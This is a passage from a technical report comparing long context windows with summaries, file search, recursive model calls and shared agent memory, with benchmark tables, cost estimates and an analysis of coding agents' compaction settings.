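Forgetting thus depends strongly on how many shared weights the training updates. But an 11% loss would be serious if it recurred with every batch of documents, and a corpus that grows daily requires many batches.

Teaching a model to use documents seems to damage it less than teaching it their contents. The training set in *Learning to Learn from Context* was full of altered names and figures, yet the model's score on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, fell only from 20.9 to 18.7 after the first stage and recovered to 20.4 after the second. The altered documents were in the context whenever the model answered, so it had little need to memorize them.

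### Very long contexts in place of continued training

If models learn more flexibly from context than from training, a long enough context might make continued training unnecessary. Epoch AI makes this argument in its essay on very long contexts. It calls the ability to keep acquiring knowledge continual learning, whether or not the weights change. The argument has four premises:

1. AI systems will probably need continual learning to be truly useful in the economy.
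2. They lack it partly because their context windows are too short to hold much experience.
3. A model can learn from earlier examples and corrections in its window.
4. Windows have been growing about thirtyfold a year, and models have become much better at using them.

If growth continues at even a fraction of that pace, a model could soon keep months of work in its context and learn from it as an employee learns on the job.

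The second premise relies on the calculation that screenshots fill a million tokens in about half an hour. At that rate, 10 billion tokens would hold 20 million seconds of recording, or about eight months of recording day and night. At eight hours a day, they would cover almost 700 working days, nearly three years of an ordinary job.

Text takes far fewer tokens. Epoch AI estimated 100,000 tokens a day by adding 30,000 for reading to 60,000 for six hours of thinking at the speed of speech, then rounding up. At that rate, 40 million tokens would cover more than a year of experience, although Epoch AI describes them as enough for several months.

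At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, a context of 40 million tokens would cost $320 to read once and $8 for every later request that uses the cache. A context of ten billion tokens would cost $80,000 to read and $2,000 for each later request, and its cache would take up about 5,200 TB in a model like Llama 3.1 405B or 50 TB at DeepSeek-V4's rate. Epoch AI acknowledges that cost is an obstacle, noting that Google DeepMind held back a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a ten-million-token window because it was too expensive.

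The experiments bear most directly on the third premise. The Kalamang result supports it, because the model learned mainly from examples, and a record of someone's work consists largely of examples. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* also supports it. The benchmark gives AI systems six series of related tasks, 301 in total, and scores them higher for building on earlier ones. Systems that Snorkel AI lists simply as in-context learning took three of the top four places among twelve, though the top four scores ranged only from 0.183 to 0.196.

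CL-bench counts against it, because a model that overlooks a rule in 10,000 tokens of documentation may also overlook a correction it received three months ago. Epoch AI itself mentions a simulation of running a vending machine business in which some models lost large sums long before their context windows were full. It also observes that models in long conversations can give too much weight to their earlier mistakes, so users prefer to start a new chat. Experience that stays in the context can therefore make a model perform worse, and a longer window would hold more of that experience.

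Epoch AI partly accepts the objection that written summaries lose tacit knowledge, but it offers several replies. A much larger window leaves room for material that the model has refined at length, for instance by using idle time to connect new information with old. The context can also hold images and sound. A learned KV cache might store a skill more densely than text does.

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) had agents play unfamiliar games repeatedly and found that they can learn more from complete records of actions and feedback than from summaries of those records as rules or strategies. This is some evidence for the objection to summaries, and also for Epoch AI's first reply, since complete records need longer windows.

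Recording a human expert is harder. Two thirds of the tokens in Epoch AI's estimate of a person's day are thoughts, which no screen recording captures, so a model that watches the recording has to guess why the expert did what they did. An AI agent's experience can be stored more completely because the agent writes out much of its reasoning. The suggestion about learned caches remains largely untested. The experiments with trained caches measured answers to questions about documents, and none checked whether a cache made from someone's work enables a model to do that work.

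## Long contexts compared with summaries, notes and search

A longer window is one way to let a model work with more text. An agent, a program in which a model works step by step and uses tools, can also replace its history with a summary, or leave documents in files and open only the parts it needs. Several recent experiments have given the same model the same material in more than one of these forms.

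### The Nvidia study

*You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues at Nvidia, 2026) argues that long contexts are unnecessary even for tasks that seem to require them. The team tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 13 benchmarks. Six consist of multi-step tasks, such as fixing bugs in real software (SWE-bench Verified), working at the command line (Terminal-Bench) or answering a question using up to 15 Wikipedia articles (FRAMES). The other seven consist of questions about long documents.

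On the tasks with many steps, one version of the agent kept its whole history in the context. The other had a context limit of 8,000 to 48,000 tokens. When its history reached roughly three quarters of the limit, the software prompted the model to stop and write a recap of established facts, changes made, failed attempts and remaining steps. A new conversation then began with only the task and the recap.

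For the long documents, one version normally received the full text. The other received the documents as files, which it searched by keyword and read at most 8,000 characters at a time. It could also compact its history but seldom needed to. In one task, the agent had to translate a Kalamang sentence using a grammar book. It searched the book's 19,000 lines for a word from the sentence and began by reading 36 lines around a match.

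The table gives results for full context first, then for a 16,000-token limit. Costs cover the whole benchmark at list prices.

| Benchmark | Opus 4.5, score | Opus 4.5, cost | GPT-5.6 Sol, score | GPT-5.6 Sol, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 70.0 → 68.8 | $420 → $313 | 84.4 → 84.6 | $168 → $203 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.2 → 48.3 | $88 → $90 | 87.6 → 85.4 | $49 → $61 |
| FRAMES | 81.0 → 79.6 | $508 → $328 | 90.2 → 87.1 | $207 → $272 |
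| LongBench v2 | 68.0 → 67.6 | $275 → $185 | 70.8 → 72.6 | $79 → $90 |
| LOONG, several complete documents per question | 70.1 → 79.3 | $1,368 → $502 | 79.3 → 82.7 | $1,090 → $423 |
| AA-LCR | 65.0 → 84.0 | $52 → $27 | 82.0 → 83.0 | $38 → $12 |
| RULER, 256,000 and 500,000 tokens | 62.5 → 95.7 | $880 → $103 | 65.5 → 96.4 | $726 → $45 |

Compaction changed accuracy little on the tasks with many steps, from a loss of 3.7 percentage points to a gain of 5.6 across all the limits. FRAMES was the clearest exception, with both models losing between 1.3 and 3.7 points at every limit. Compaction hurt smaller open models more. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen 3 Coder Next fell from 53.0% to 3.6% at the 16,000-token limit, mostly because it wrote so much that it had little room to make progress between compactions. Four other open models lost between 3.6 and 13.4 points.

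Most of these tasks were too short to test the paper's claim properly. When runs kept their full history, the median peak on SWE-bench Verified was 32,000 tokens for Opus 4.5 and 18,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol. At a limit of 48,000 tokens, more than half the runs never compacted. The results are therefore weak evidence about work that would fill a million-token window.

On the longer documents, the searching agents often did better than the models given the full text. Part of the gain may come from extra reasoning. On LOONG, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote fewer than 100 tokens per question when it had the full text and about 8,600 when it searched. On LongBench v2, Opus 4.5 wrote about as much with search as with the full text, and its scores were practically equal. The RULER results are more favorable to search, since GPT-5.6 Sol wrote less when it searched and still scored far higher. Opus 4.5 could not have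 read the RULER inputs whole, because its window holds only 200,000 tokens.

Belcak and colleagues estimate much larger savings than the table shows, from 2.2 to 8.8 times on the multi-step tasks and up to 233 times on documents. They assume that a provider would charge a fifth of the list price for all tokens when the context limit is 16,000 tokens or less. They base this on tests with three open models, which generated 3.6 to 7 times as many tokens per second with a window of 16,000 tokens as with 256,000. But they also price every full-history run at the rate for the largest window, although a typical run was far shorter.

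At list prices, the 16,000-token limit made GPT-5.6 Sol more expensive on all six multi-step benchmarks, though by only a few cents on one. Compaction saves mainly on rereading cached text, which is already cheap, and it adds new input and output. Claude Fable 5.2's cache prices reduce the benefit further. At those prices, the tokens that Opus 4.5 used on SWE-bench Verified would cost $420 with the full history and $424 with compaction. Savings on long documents are more dependable because most of the text never reaches the model.

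### Programs that read the corpus

An agent that searches files still has to bring every passage it wants to use into its own context. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, avoid this by letting the model write programs that pass text to other copies of the model. A recursive language model (RLM) works as follows:

1. The software stores the whole input as a variable in a Python session. It tells the model only how long the input is, how it begins and how to access the rest.
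2. The model writes code that examines the input, for instance by printing a sample, searching for a name or cutting the text into pieces.
3. The code can call another copy of the model, or a cheaper model, on any piece. A loop of a few lines can make thousands of calls.
4. The software runs the code and keeps the results in further variables. The model sees only a short extract of anything the code prints.
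5. The model continues with more code until it has put an answer into a designated variable, which the software returns to the user.

*Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) describes a recent version in which the software cuts off printed output after about 20,000 characters, while each call can take about 500,000 characters. Neither the input nor the answer has to fit into the first model's context window.

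Zhang and colleagues tested the method with GPT-5, which had a 272,000-token window, and used the cheaper GPT-5-mini for the calls. The table gives scores out of 100 and the average cost per question. Oolong-Pairs is a new variant of *Oolong* whose answers depend on nearly every pair of entries. It is scored with F1, which penalizes both missing and wrong items in a list.

| Task | Input tokens | Full text | Keyword search | Repeated summaries | RLM |
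|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about code | 23,000–4.2 million | 24.0 ($0.13) | 22.0 ($0.06) | 58.0 ($1.31) | 62.0 ($0.11) |
| Research questions on 1,000 documents | 6–11 million | 0 (too long) | 51.0 ($0.71) | 70.5 ($0.57) | 91.3 ($0.99) |
| *Oolong* | 131,000 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 38.0 ($0.61) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 56.0 ($0.43) |
| Oolong-Pairs | 32,000 | 0.1 ($0.16) | 24.7 ($0.75) | 0.1 ($0.13) | 58.0 ($0.33) |

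The team also varied the input length from about 8,000 to a million tokens. GPT-5 on its own did well at finding a single fact in long inputs, but its scores on *Oolong* fell at shorter lengths, and its scores on Oolong-Pairs fell at even shorter ones. The RLM's scores declined more slowly and were consistently higher than GPT-5's beyond about 16,000 tokens.

On the research questions, the RLM evidently skipped much of the text. It cost an average of $0.99 per question, while reading all of the text with GPT-5-mini would have cost $1.50 to $2.75. Costs varied widely because in some runs the model struggled to find an answer and kept making calls.

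A version that could run code but not call other copies of the model scored 88.0 on the research questions, close to the full method's score, but only 36.0 on *Oolong*. OpenCode, a coding agent with the documents in a file, scored 94.0 on the research questions but 4.8 on Oolong-Pairs. Searching files is thus enough to find evidence in a large collection, but calls to other copies become important when the model has to interpret every entry. Once the model has labeled each entry, an ordinary program can compare all the pairs with very little computation.

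The comparison with summaries somewhat favors the RLM because the team had GPT-5-nano, a weaker model than GPT-5-mini, write the summaries. The RLM also depends on the model's programming ability. With Qwen3-Coder, letting the copies make further calls lowered the score on the code questions from 56 to 44, because syntax errors spread from one level to the next.

### Retrieval in several steps

Keyword search fails if the question and the passage use different words. Vector retrieval converts both into vectors and picks the passages whose vectors are most similar to the question's. A single search may still miss part of the evidence for a multi-hop question, because the question does not contain the name that links one passage to the next. Hu and Ji (2026), in *S²LMR*, describe a retriever that searches repeatedly:

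1. It splits the text into chunks and computes a vector for each one.
2. It computes a vector for the question and selects the chunk that matches it best.
3. It adds this chunk to the question, computes a new vector for the combination and selects the next chunk.
4. After the last step, a language model answers from the selected chunks.

The retriever also factors in whether a chunk comes before or after those already found. This helps with questions like "Where was the apple before the bathroom?", where the latest mention of the apple may be the wrong one.

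BABILong, the main test, hides short statements about people and objects in the text of books. S²LMR's average accuracy across five types of question stayed above 95% with inputs of up to 10 million tokens, although its training texts had only about 2,000 tokens. On questions that require three steps, an older method, Beam Retriever, found the complete set of facts only 20–30% of the time. Training S²LMR took 2.25 hours on one workstation GPU. Most of its advantage came from practice in rejecting wrong passages from the same text. When the wrong passages used in training came from other texts, its success rate in finding the facts fell from 99% to 28%.

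Answering a question about a text of 10 million tokens took 279 seconds, compared with 28 seconds for a text of 1 million. Later questions about the same text should be much faster, because the retriever can reuse the chunk vectors.

These results are stronger evidence about length than about difficulty, because S²LMR had trained on the same kind of questions and BABILong's simple statements stand out from the novels around them. On MuSiQue, which uses real Wikipedia paragraphs, S²LMR found all the necessary paragraphs for 67% of the questions, although the texts had only 2,000 to 3,000 tokens. After training on a different set of questions, it found them for 54%, even with up to four steps. On RULER with a million tokens, it retrieved planted facts 99.8% of the time, but the language model it worked with answered only 59% of the multi-hop questions correctly.

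### What repeated summaries lose

Zhang (2026), in *The Ultra-Long Context Paradox*, argues for longer windows because each compaction requires guessing what later work will need, and over enough rounds some guesses will be wrong. Zhang estimates that an agent with a 128,000-token window has to compact eight times in four hours, while one with a million-token window might not have to compact at all. Even if the original documents stay in a file, the reasons for a decision and the alternatives the model rejected may exist only in the history.

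Suppose that every detail has a 90% chance of surviving each summary, independently of the others. After eight rounds, the chance for a detail from the first half hour is

0.9^8 ≈ 0.43.

Details from later in the session go through fewer rounds, so about 64% of details survive on average. But if a decision requires three details from the first half hour, the chance that all three survive is 0.43³, or 8%.

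Real losses are not independent. Some details are easier to keep than others, and a model that has put something in one summary will probably put it in the next. If half the details have a 99% chance of surviving each round and the other half 81%, an average of 90% still survive the first round, but 55% remain after eight rounds, compared with 43% if every detail had a 90% chance each round. Details can also be lost all at once. If each round has a 10% chance of destroying the whole summary, a single detail again has a 43% chance of surviving eight rounds, but the chance that three details all survive is also 43%.

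Such sudden losses do occur. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, studied a method in which a model keeps notes on how to solve office-type tasks and rewrites all the notes after each task. After 60 steps, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next rewrite, the model shortened them to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, a drop that the average of many earlier rounds would not have predicted. The model had reached 63.7% without any notes.

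To address this, the team stores the notes as separate numbered items. The model proposes additions and corrections, and ordinary software merges them, so a single bad rewrite cannot erase all the notes. The software also removes duplicates and counts how often each item helped or misled the model.

Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026), in *Forget Freely, Grep Later*, measured how much an agent gains when it can search what its summaries leave out. They gave Qwen3.5-9B a context window of 32,768 tokens and trained a separate copy for each way of managing the context. Their method, GrepMem, writes summaries and saves every message in a text file that the agent can search by keyword. A comparison agent kept notes and an archive in addition to a searchable history.

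| Task | Summaries only | Notes, archive and search | Summaries and a searchable log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact values from a stream of records | 13.9 | 99.9 | 97.4 |
| Finding and counting entries in service logs | 6.6 | 50.0 | 95.3 |
| Three research questions at once | 38.1 | 39.9 | 46.9 |
| Questions about another agent's recorded work | 45.2 | 45.4 | 46.1 |

The records and logs had between 33,000 and 968,000 tokens, and the agent saw the questions only after reading them. As the telephone directory example showed, a summary cannot include every value someone might ask for. The questions about recorded work also came afterwards, but many of them concerned causes or changes, which the summaries had kept. For these questions, searching the log used 2.3 times as many tokens for almost no benefit. Deleting old tool outputs, another common method according to *LOCA-bench* (2026), did little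 better than summaries on the records and logs.

The research task involved 25 to 27 compactions. If each compaction had a 90% chance of preserving a finding, one from the start would have only a 7% chance of surviving 25 of them. The agent with summaries alone did much better than that, probably because it knew the questions and could copy its findings from one summary to the next. GrepMem's lead on this task is less secure than the table suggests, because before the additional training it scored 40.9 and the agent with summaries alone scored 45.2. On the records and logs, GrepMem was far ahead both before and after training.

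The Nvidia team went further and had the agent write a new recap after every action. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.5 solved 70.2% of the tasks this way and 70.0% with its full history, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 82.4% with recaps and 84.4% with its full history. The largest context in a typical run with recaps was only 7,000 to 8,000 tokens. An agent that lost a tenth of what it needed at each recap could hardly have finished the work. But coding agents are well protected against such losses, because they see the full task description again every time and the code stays on disk.

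Belcak and colleagues found that selecting facts for the remaining work was more effective than summarizing the history evenly. Developers can also train a separate model to write the summaries. *SUMONE* (2026) reports that a small model trained this way cut the cost of web research tasks by 77% compared with keeping the full history, while F1 fell by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Direct evidence that a longer window would do better is harder to find. Zhang's essay cites MiMo-V2.5-Pro, a model with a million-token window, which wrote a compiler in 4.3 hours and passed all 233 hidden tests. This run was not compared with one that used a small window and regular compaction, so it shows that long sessions can work but not that they need a long window.

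### Which questions need the whole corpus

Questions that name a person, a product or an event rarely require a long context. In the Nvidia study, the agent processed roughly the same amount of text even as the documents grew longer. Search can also work for questions that lead from one passage to the next, as long as each passage contains enough information to find the next one.

To calculate a total, the model must read every relevant entry, but an RLM can do this in portions and leave the counting to a program. This is still unreliable, at least with GPT-5, as the RLM's score of 56 on *Oolong* shows. Dividing the work also causes errors. If two reports of the same accident fall in different portions, the program counts the accident twice unless both reports give it the same identifier.

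Contradictions between papers are easier to find when someone can say in advance what to compare. If papers disagree about the value of a constant, copies of the model can enter each value in a table, and a program can find the differences. But if two papers make incompatible assumptions, the table may have no column for them. An agent could search for passages that conflict with each claim, but it may miss one that is worded differently. A model can be sure of comparing two passages only if both are in its context at the same time.

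Unexpected links are the hardest case, because nobody knows what to search for. Guaranteeing that every two passages appear together at least once means dividing the corpus into parts of half a window each and reading every pair of parts. A corpus of N tokens and a window of W give 2N/W parts and about 2N²/W² pairs, so the model has to read a total of about

2N² / W tokens.

For the 300-person company, with an archive of 100 million tokens and a window of one million, reading every pair of parts together would take 20 billion tokens. At Claude Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million, this would cost about $160,000, or roughly $83,000 if one part of each pair comes from the cache, compared with $800 for reading the archive once. Even after reading every pair, the model might overlook a connection between two passages in the same window.

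Making the window ten times as long would cut the total reading by a factor of 10, while compressing the archive to a tenth of its length would cut it by a factor of 100, because N is squared in the formula. But the compressed text would have to keep the details that form the link.

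## What agents in use show about condensing and sharing knowledge

OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, two widely used coding agents, run into the limits of the context window in everyday work, so their makers have had to decide when to condense an agent's history, what to keep word for word and what to store in files. The companies can see how well these choices work on real projects, but they publish the settings more often than the measurements behind them.

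### What happens when the context fills up

A coding agent works in a loop. The model generates a command, and the software runs it, adds the result to the history and sends the whole history back to the model. One request from a user can lead to hundreds of commands, which may fill the context window (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). Codex therefore compacts the history once it passes a set length.

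In an early version of Codex, the user had to type a command to compact the conversation, and the model then wrote a summary that replaced the history. Codex now compacts automatically, and OpenAI's server returns a shorter list of items that replaces the history. One item is encrypted. Bolin writes that it "preserves the model's latent understanding" of the conversation, and OpenAI's developer guide calls it opaque and not meant for people to interpret. Outsiders can't tell whether it contains a written summary, soft tokens or something else. A colleague can read a written summary, correct it or give it to another company's model, but can't do any of this with the encrypted item.

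The forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID* quotes a version of the documentation in which compaction kept all the user's messages word for word. Only the model's messages, reasoning, commands and command results went into the encrypted item. The current guide says more loosely that the new context can include items from the old one. Keeping the user's messages protects instructions, but a conversation would hardly shrink if the user had pasted in most of the text.

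OpenAI has also trained models to work this way. According to Neowin's *OpenAI announces GPT‑5.1-Codex-Max, a new coding model built for long-running tasks*, the company said the model could work reliably over millions of tokens in a single task by repeatedly compacting its context.

OpenAI requires the history to fit into the context window before compaction, so an agent has to read a larger corpus in portions and compact after each. If it compacts at 500,000 tokens and keeps 20,000 each time, it would have to compact 208 times to read the 300-person company's archive of 100 million tokens. The final 20,000 tokens would have to represent everything it had read, a compression ratio of about 5,000.

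According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, the model writes a summary that replaces the older turns of the conversation, and the developer can keep the most recent turns word for word. The model can also write the summary in the background while the agent continues to work. Anthropic gives two reasons for compacting: the conversation has to fit into the window, and the quality of the answers declines as the conversation grows. The decline in quality would be a reason to compact even if windows had no limit.

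Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a simpler method, which deletes the oldest tool results and leaves a placeholder in place of each. This works well for the contents of a file that the agent can open again. It is riskier for the result of an hours-long experiment, unless the agent has saved that result.

Claude Code combines a summary with fresh copies of important files. The table follows Anthropic's documentation for the program.

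| Material in the context | What happens at compaction |
|---|---|
| Conversation history | A structured summary replaces it |
| Main instruction file of the project | The software reads it again from disk |
| Files the agent has read or edited | Up to five return, starting with the most recently modified; a file over 5,000 tokens returns only as a path |
| Instructions for one part of the project | They return when the agent next opens a matching file |
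| Skills, which are stored procedures for particular tasks | They return, but long ones lose their end and the oldest may drop out |
| Instructions that the user gave only in the chat | They survive only if the summary includes them |

At most 25,000 tokens of file contents return automatically. At about 20 tokens per line, the rate implied by Mirendil's figures for code, a file of more than 250 lines comes back only as a path. The agent can use the path to reopen the file if necessary, because the original remains on disk. Colaco and Lahjouji recommend this kind of recoverable memory.

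The chat has no such backup in the new context. If a user tells the agent mid-session not to change a certain table, and the summary omits this, nothing in the remaining context shows that the rule existed. Anthropic recommends moving such instructions into a file. Users can also tell Claude Code to focus the summary on, say, a particular bug. Knowing what later questions will be about makes it easier to decide what to keep, as the theorems on compression would suggest.

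### What default settings reveal

On October 12, 2026, OpenAI raised the default context length of GPT-6.1 Sol in its Codex and Work products from 272,000 to 500,000 tokens, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI宣布GPT-6.1 Sol默认上下文长度从272k提升至500k* (2026). Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said that the longer setting would make compaction much less frequent and help with tasks that depend on many complicated details. Sottiaux also said that OpenAI had tested it thoroughly and found it the best balance for the great majority of users. Users can set a different length, up to one million tokens.

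The next table gives estimates of how often an agent compacts its context under different settings. The estimates are for an agent that takes in five million tokens of new material in equal steps, compacts exactly when its context reaches the stated length, and keeps 20,000 tokens each time.

| Setting | Length at compaction | Number of compactions | Average context at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
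| Default in Anthropic's programming interface, May 2026 | 150,000 | 38 | 85,000 |
| OpenAI's agents with GPT-6.1 Sol, before the change | 272,000 | 19 | 146,000 |
| OpenAI's agents with GPT-6.1 Sol, after the change | 500,000 | 10 | 260,000 |
| Claude Code with a million-token window | 967,000 | 5 | 494,000 |

OpenAI's change roughly halves the number of compactions but makes the model reread 78% more text at each step. Caching makes the extra rereading inexpensive. *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* lists cached input at $0.10 per million tokens, half of GPT-6 Sol's price, so 260,000 cached tokens cost 2.6 cents.

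OpenAI's choice is some evidence that compaction loses things users need, since the company would otherwise have little reason to spend more on longer contexts. It is also evidence that a full million tokens has disadvantages for most users, since OpenAI could have made that the default. But a balance of experience and performance can include speed and cost as well as accuracy, and IT之家's report gives no test scores for the different lengths. Sottiaux also expects OpenAI to raise the limit further, so 500,000 tokens is unlikely to stay the best length.

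Pricing probably influenced the earlier default of 272,000 tokens, which is exactly the length above which OpenAI doubles its input prices for GPT-6 Astra. When OpenAI raised the default, it also stopped applying the long-context charge to subscribers' use of GPT-6.1 Sol. The model's ability to read long inputs cannot explain why the default and the charge changed together.

Users report that the default context window for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex shrank from 372,000 tokens to 272,000, although OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* lists a window of 1,050,000. One user complained that compaction lost more important information with the shorter window. This complaint is weak evidence about the average user, because people who noticed no difference had no reason to write.

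Anthropic's settings show even more clearly that a default is not a measurement of usable context length, since the same model can compact at very different lengths in different products. Claude Sonnet 5 compacts at 500,000 tokens in the Cowork application. In Claude Code, models with a million-token window compact at about 967,000, according to *Claude Code Context Window*, a blog post by the developer-tools vendor Unblocked. In May, Anthropic's automatic compaction for developers' own programs had a default of 150,000 tokens and a minimum of 50,000.

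These defaults also reflect the work that people do with the products. An agent that interviews customers or follows a legal negotiation has no equivalent of the code on disk, so a setting that suits programmers may compact its context too often.

### What agents keep between sessions

Compaction carries knowledge forward within one session, but the agents rely mainly on files to carry it into the next. Claude Code reads a file called CLAUDE.md at the start of every session. People write most of its contents, such as project conventions and test commands. They share the file through version control, which keeps every earlier version, so a team can restore the old text after a bad edit. Being able to do so would also have limited the damage in the experiment where a model cut its notes from 18,282 tokens to 122.

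Codex uses a similar file, AGENTS.md. According to Anthropic's documentation on memory, Claude Code can also read that file, and does so by default when the project has no CLAUDE.md. One text file can therefore serve agents from competing companies.

The agents also write their own notes. Claude Code saves corrections, project decisions, places to look things up and information about the user. It omits what it can work out from the code, such as where files are. This saves space and prevents some errors, because a note about the code can become wrong when someone changes the code.

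Claude Code keeps an index of these notes and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of it, whichever is less. It opens the detailed notes only when it needs them. At four characters per token, 25 kilobytes is about 6,000 tokens, or 0.6% of a million-token window. If the index grows beyond the limit, the software returns an error that includes an instruction for the model to rewrite it, and anything past the limit is not loaded in the next session.

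Anthropic sets no comparably tight limit for CLAUDE.md, but recommends fewer than 200 lines because the model follows longer files less reliably. It also warns that the model may choose arbitrarily between two contradictory instructions. Neither problem comes from a lack of space, since the advice applies even to models with million-token windows, which could hold thousands of such lines. The advice agrees with results on CL-bench, where models overlooked rules in contexts that filled about 1% of the window.

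If the agents of the company's 300 employees each added one line a week to a shared file, the file would exceed the recommended 200 lines within the first week. Someone would have to condense the additions or sort them into files by subject. Claude Code supports such sorting by loading some rules only when the agent opens a matching file. The shared record then depends on which parts are selected, as does any store outside the context window.

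Much of what an agent learns does not reach other people's agents. Claude Code's automatic notes stay on one machine. Codex has a comparable feature that also stores its notes locally. A May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Memories* described this feature as off by default. OpenAI advises teams to keep mandatory rules in AGENTS.md or in the project's documentation. If one agent discovers why a test keeps failing, an agent on a colleague's computer may have to discover it again unless someone copies the explanation into a shared file.

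Storing notes locally limits the harm from a mistaken note to the agents on one machine. It also keeps one employee's private information from reaching another. Codex automatically removes passwords and similar secrets from its notes, but OpenAI still tells users to check the files before sharing them. A shared record would need this check for every contribution.

### Dividing work among many agents

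An agent can hand a large reading task to a subagent, another model instance with its own context window. In Claude Code, only the subagent's summary and a little technical information return to the main agent. The main agent can therefore draw on thousands of lines without filling its own context window.

The subagents' combined findings still have to fit into the main agent's window, as they do whenever reading is split among agents. They can write longer reports to files, but then the main agent has to decide which ones to open.

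Mirendil describes Lor, which was in private beta in November 2026, as a system that runs hundreds of agents that write code and carry out experiments for days. The company also reports that one researcher working with agents trained the coding model behind Fern from scratch in three and a half months, for less than $10 million in computation.

These statements show that a company can keep large agent teams busy on a long project, but not how much the agents learned from each other. The announcement doesn't explain how the agents divided the reading, how they recorded their results or how often one used another's findings. It also includes no comparison with a team that lacked a shared record, so the researcher's skill, the strength of the underlying models and the amount of computation could all explain the result.

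Such reports are harder to interpret because companies choose which projects to describe, and Mirendil did so while announcing that it had raised $1 billion. If a method succeeds in one project out of ten, a company that tries it on 20 projects has an 88% chance of at least one success to report. Outsiders would need to know about the other projects to estimate how often the method works.

A convincing test would give two teams of agents the same model, the same tasks and the same amount of computation, and allow only one team to read its members' earlier work. The computation has to be equal because reading takes computation that the other team could use for further attempts. The test would also have to run long enough for the record to grow, because ten notes are easier to search and keep correct than ten thousand.

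### A preprint server for agents

*AgentRxiv* (2025) proposes a shared record for research agents, modeled on arXiv. Its basic unit is an agent laboratory, a system of agents that carries out a research project and writes a paper about it. The shared part works as follows:

1. A laboratory sends a search query to the server.
2. The server returns papers by other laboratories that resemble the query.
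3. The laboratory uses them in its own project.
4. It uploads its finished paper.
5. Other laboratories can find the paper immediately, without working in step with its authors.

The purpose is to let independent laboratories build on each other's results instead of starting from nothing. The server runs as a local web application, so people can also read the papers.

The server can hold far more than any context window, but a laboratory sees only what the search returns. If a hundred laboratories each uploaded one paper a day, they would add 1.6 million tokens daily at the average length of an arXiv paper, which is more than a million-token window can hold. After a month, a laboratory that read 20 papers before each project would read less than 1% of the collection each time.

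Like retrieval in general, the search may also miss a useful method from a different field. A longer context would let the laboratory read more of the search results, but not the papers the search missed.

### Duplicated work and stale entries

Several obstacles to sharing would remain even if every agent could read the whole record. One is that a record of finished papers doesn't show what others are working on. Suppose that 100 laboratories read the same papers, see the same 100 promising experiments and each choose one at random. The expected number of different experiments is

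100 × (1 − 0.99^100) ≈ 63,

so 37 of the 100 repeat another laboratory's work. Real choices would probably overlap more, since agents that use the same model and read the same papers tend to prefer the same ideas. A shared list of experiments in progress would prevent much of this and takes up very little space. Some repetition is useful, but deliberate checks of important results are worth more than accidental ones.

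Entries also become outdated. Claude Code records when it wrote each note, which helps a reader judge how old the note is but not whether it is still true. It does not delete old notes automatically. If 2% of the facts in a field change each month and nobody revises the record, about 22% of the entries from a year ago are now wrong.

Anthropic offers an audit in which the model looks for contradictions between instruction files and for references to files that no longer exist. It then proposes corrections for the user to approve. This works because the model can compare the instructions with the project itself. An outdated scientific result is harder to detect, since there may be nothing to compare it with except other papers. A similarity search may also rank the old paper as high as its correction, because both are about the same subject.

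When agents on many machines have each noted the same mistaken fact, correcting one copy leaves the others unchanged. A single shared entry avoids this, as long as agents look it up each time instead of copying it into their own notes.

### Copied errors and the cost of checking

An agent that reuses a result usually also inherits its errors, and compaction can make them harder to find. For example, an agent might wrongly conclude that a test fails because of the network connection. If the summary keeps this conclusion but omits the test's output, the model's context no longer contains the evidence that the conclusion is wrong. A person can't inspect the summary either if it is stored in OpenAI's encrypted item. Codex's memory files are safer in this respect because they include supporting evidence from earlier sessions along with the summaries.

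In a shared record, errors can spread much further. AgentRxiv makes papers available as soon as a laboratory submits them, so a false result can reach other laboratories before anyone has repeated the experiment. A simple calculation shows how quickly this could matter. Suppose each paper introduces a new error with a probability of 5% and depends on five papers from the previous generation, and that any error in those papers makes the new one wrong. If errors are independent, the share of correct papers in generation g is

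s_g = 0.95 × (s_{g−1})^5, starting from s_1 = 0.95.

| Chance of a new error per paper | First generation correct | Second generation | Third generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 74% | 20% |
| 1% | 99% | 94% | 73% |

These figures are pessimistic. Papers often cite work that their conclusions do not depend on, and an experiment that relies on a false result may fail and reveal the error. Still, the difference between the rows shows that checking early results is especially valuable, because many later papers depend on them.

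Rereading a 16,000-token paper with Claude Fable 5.2 costs about 13 cents and can reveal a mistake in an argument or a table that contradicts the text. Checking whether the reported measurements are real usually requires repeating the experiment, which costs about as much as doing it the first time.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many others will use the result. If a result is wrong with probability e, and n laboratories are each about to spend an amount B on work that would then be worthless, the expected waste is n × e × B. Repeating the original experiment at a cost of C pays off if

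n × e × B > C,

assuming that the repetition reliably detects an error. When all the experiments cost the same and 5% of results are wrong, it pays off with more than 20 laboratories. A single laboratory would spend more on the check than it could expect to save, so each may decide to skip it even when the group would benefit. If all of them check separately, they pay for the same repetition many times.

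The group therefore has to assign the check to one laboratory and record the method and result where the others will find them. The method matters because an agent that uses the same model and flawed code may repeat the original mistake.

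## The record of context-window growth and whether it will continue

Agents compact their history and search through files partly because their material doesn't fit in the context window. While windows were growing quickly, a company could expect this problem to go away within a few years. But the largest windows found on sale in late 2026 are no larger than the largest in April 2025.

### From 512 tokens to ten million

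The first four rows of the table come from Rickard, in *The Context Length Observation*, and the others from Epoch AI's data.

| Release | Model | Context window (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | GPT-1 | 512 |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 1,024 |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 2,048 |
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 4,096 |
| June 2023 | GPT-4, long version | 32,000 |
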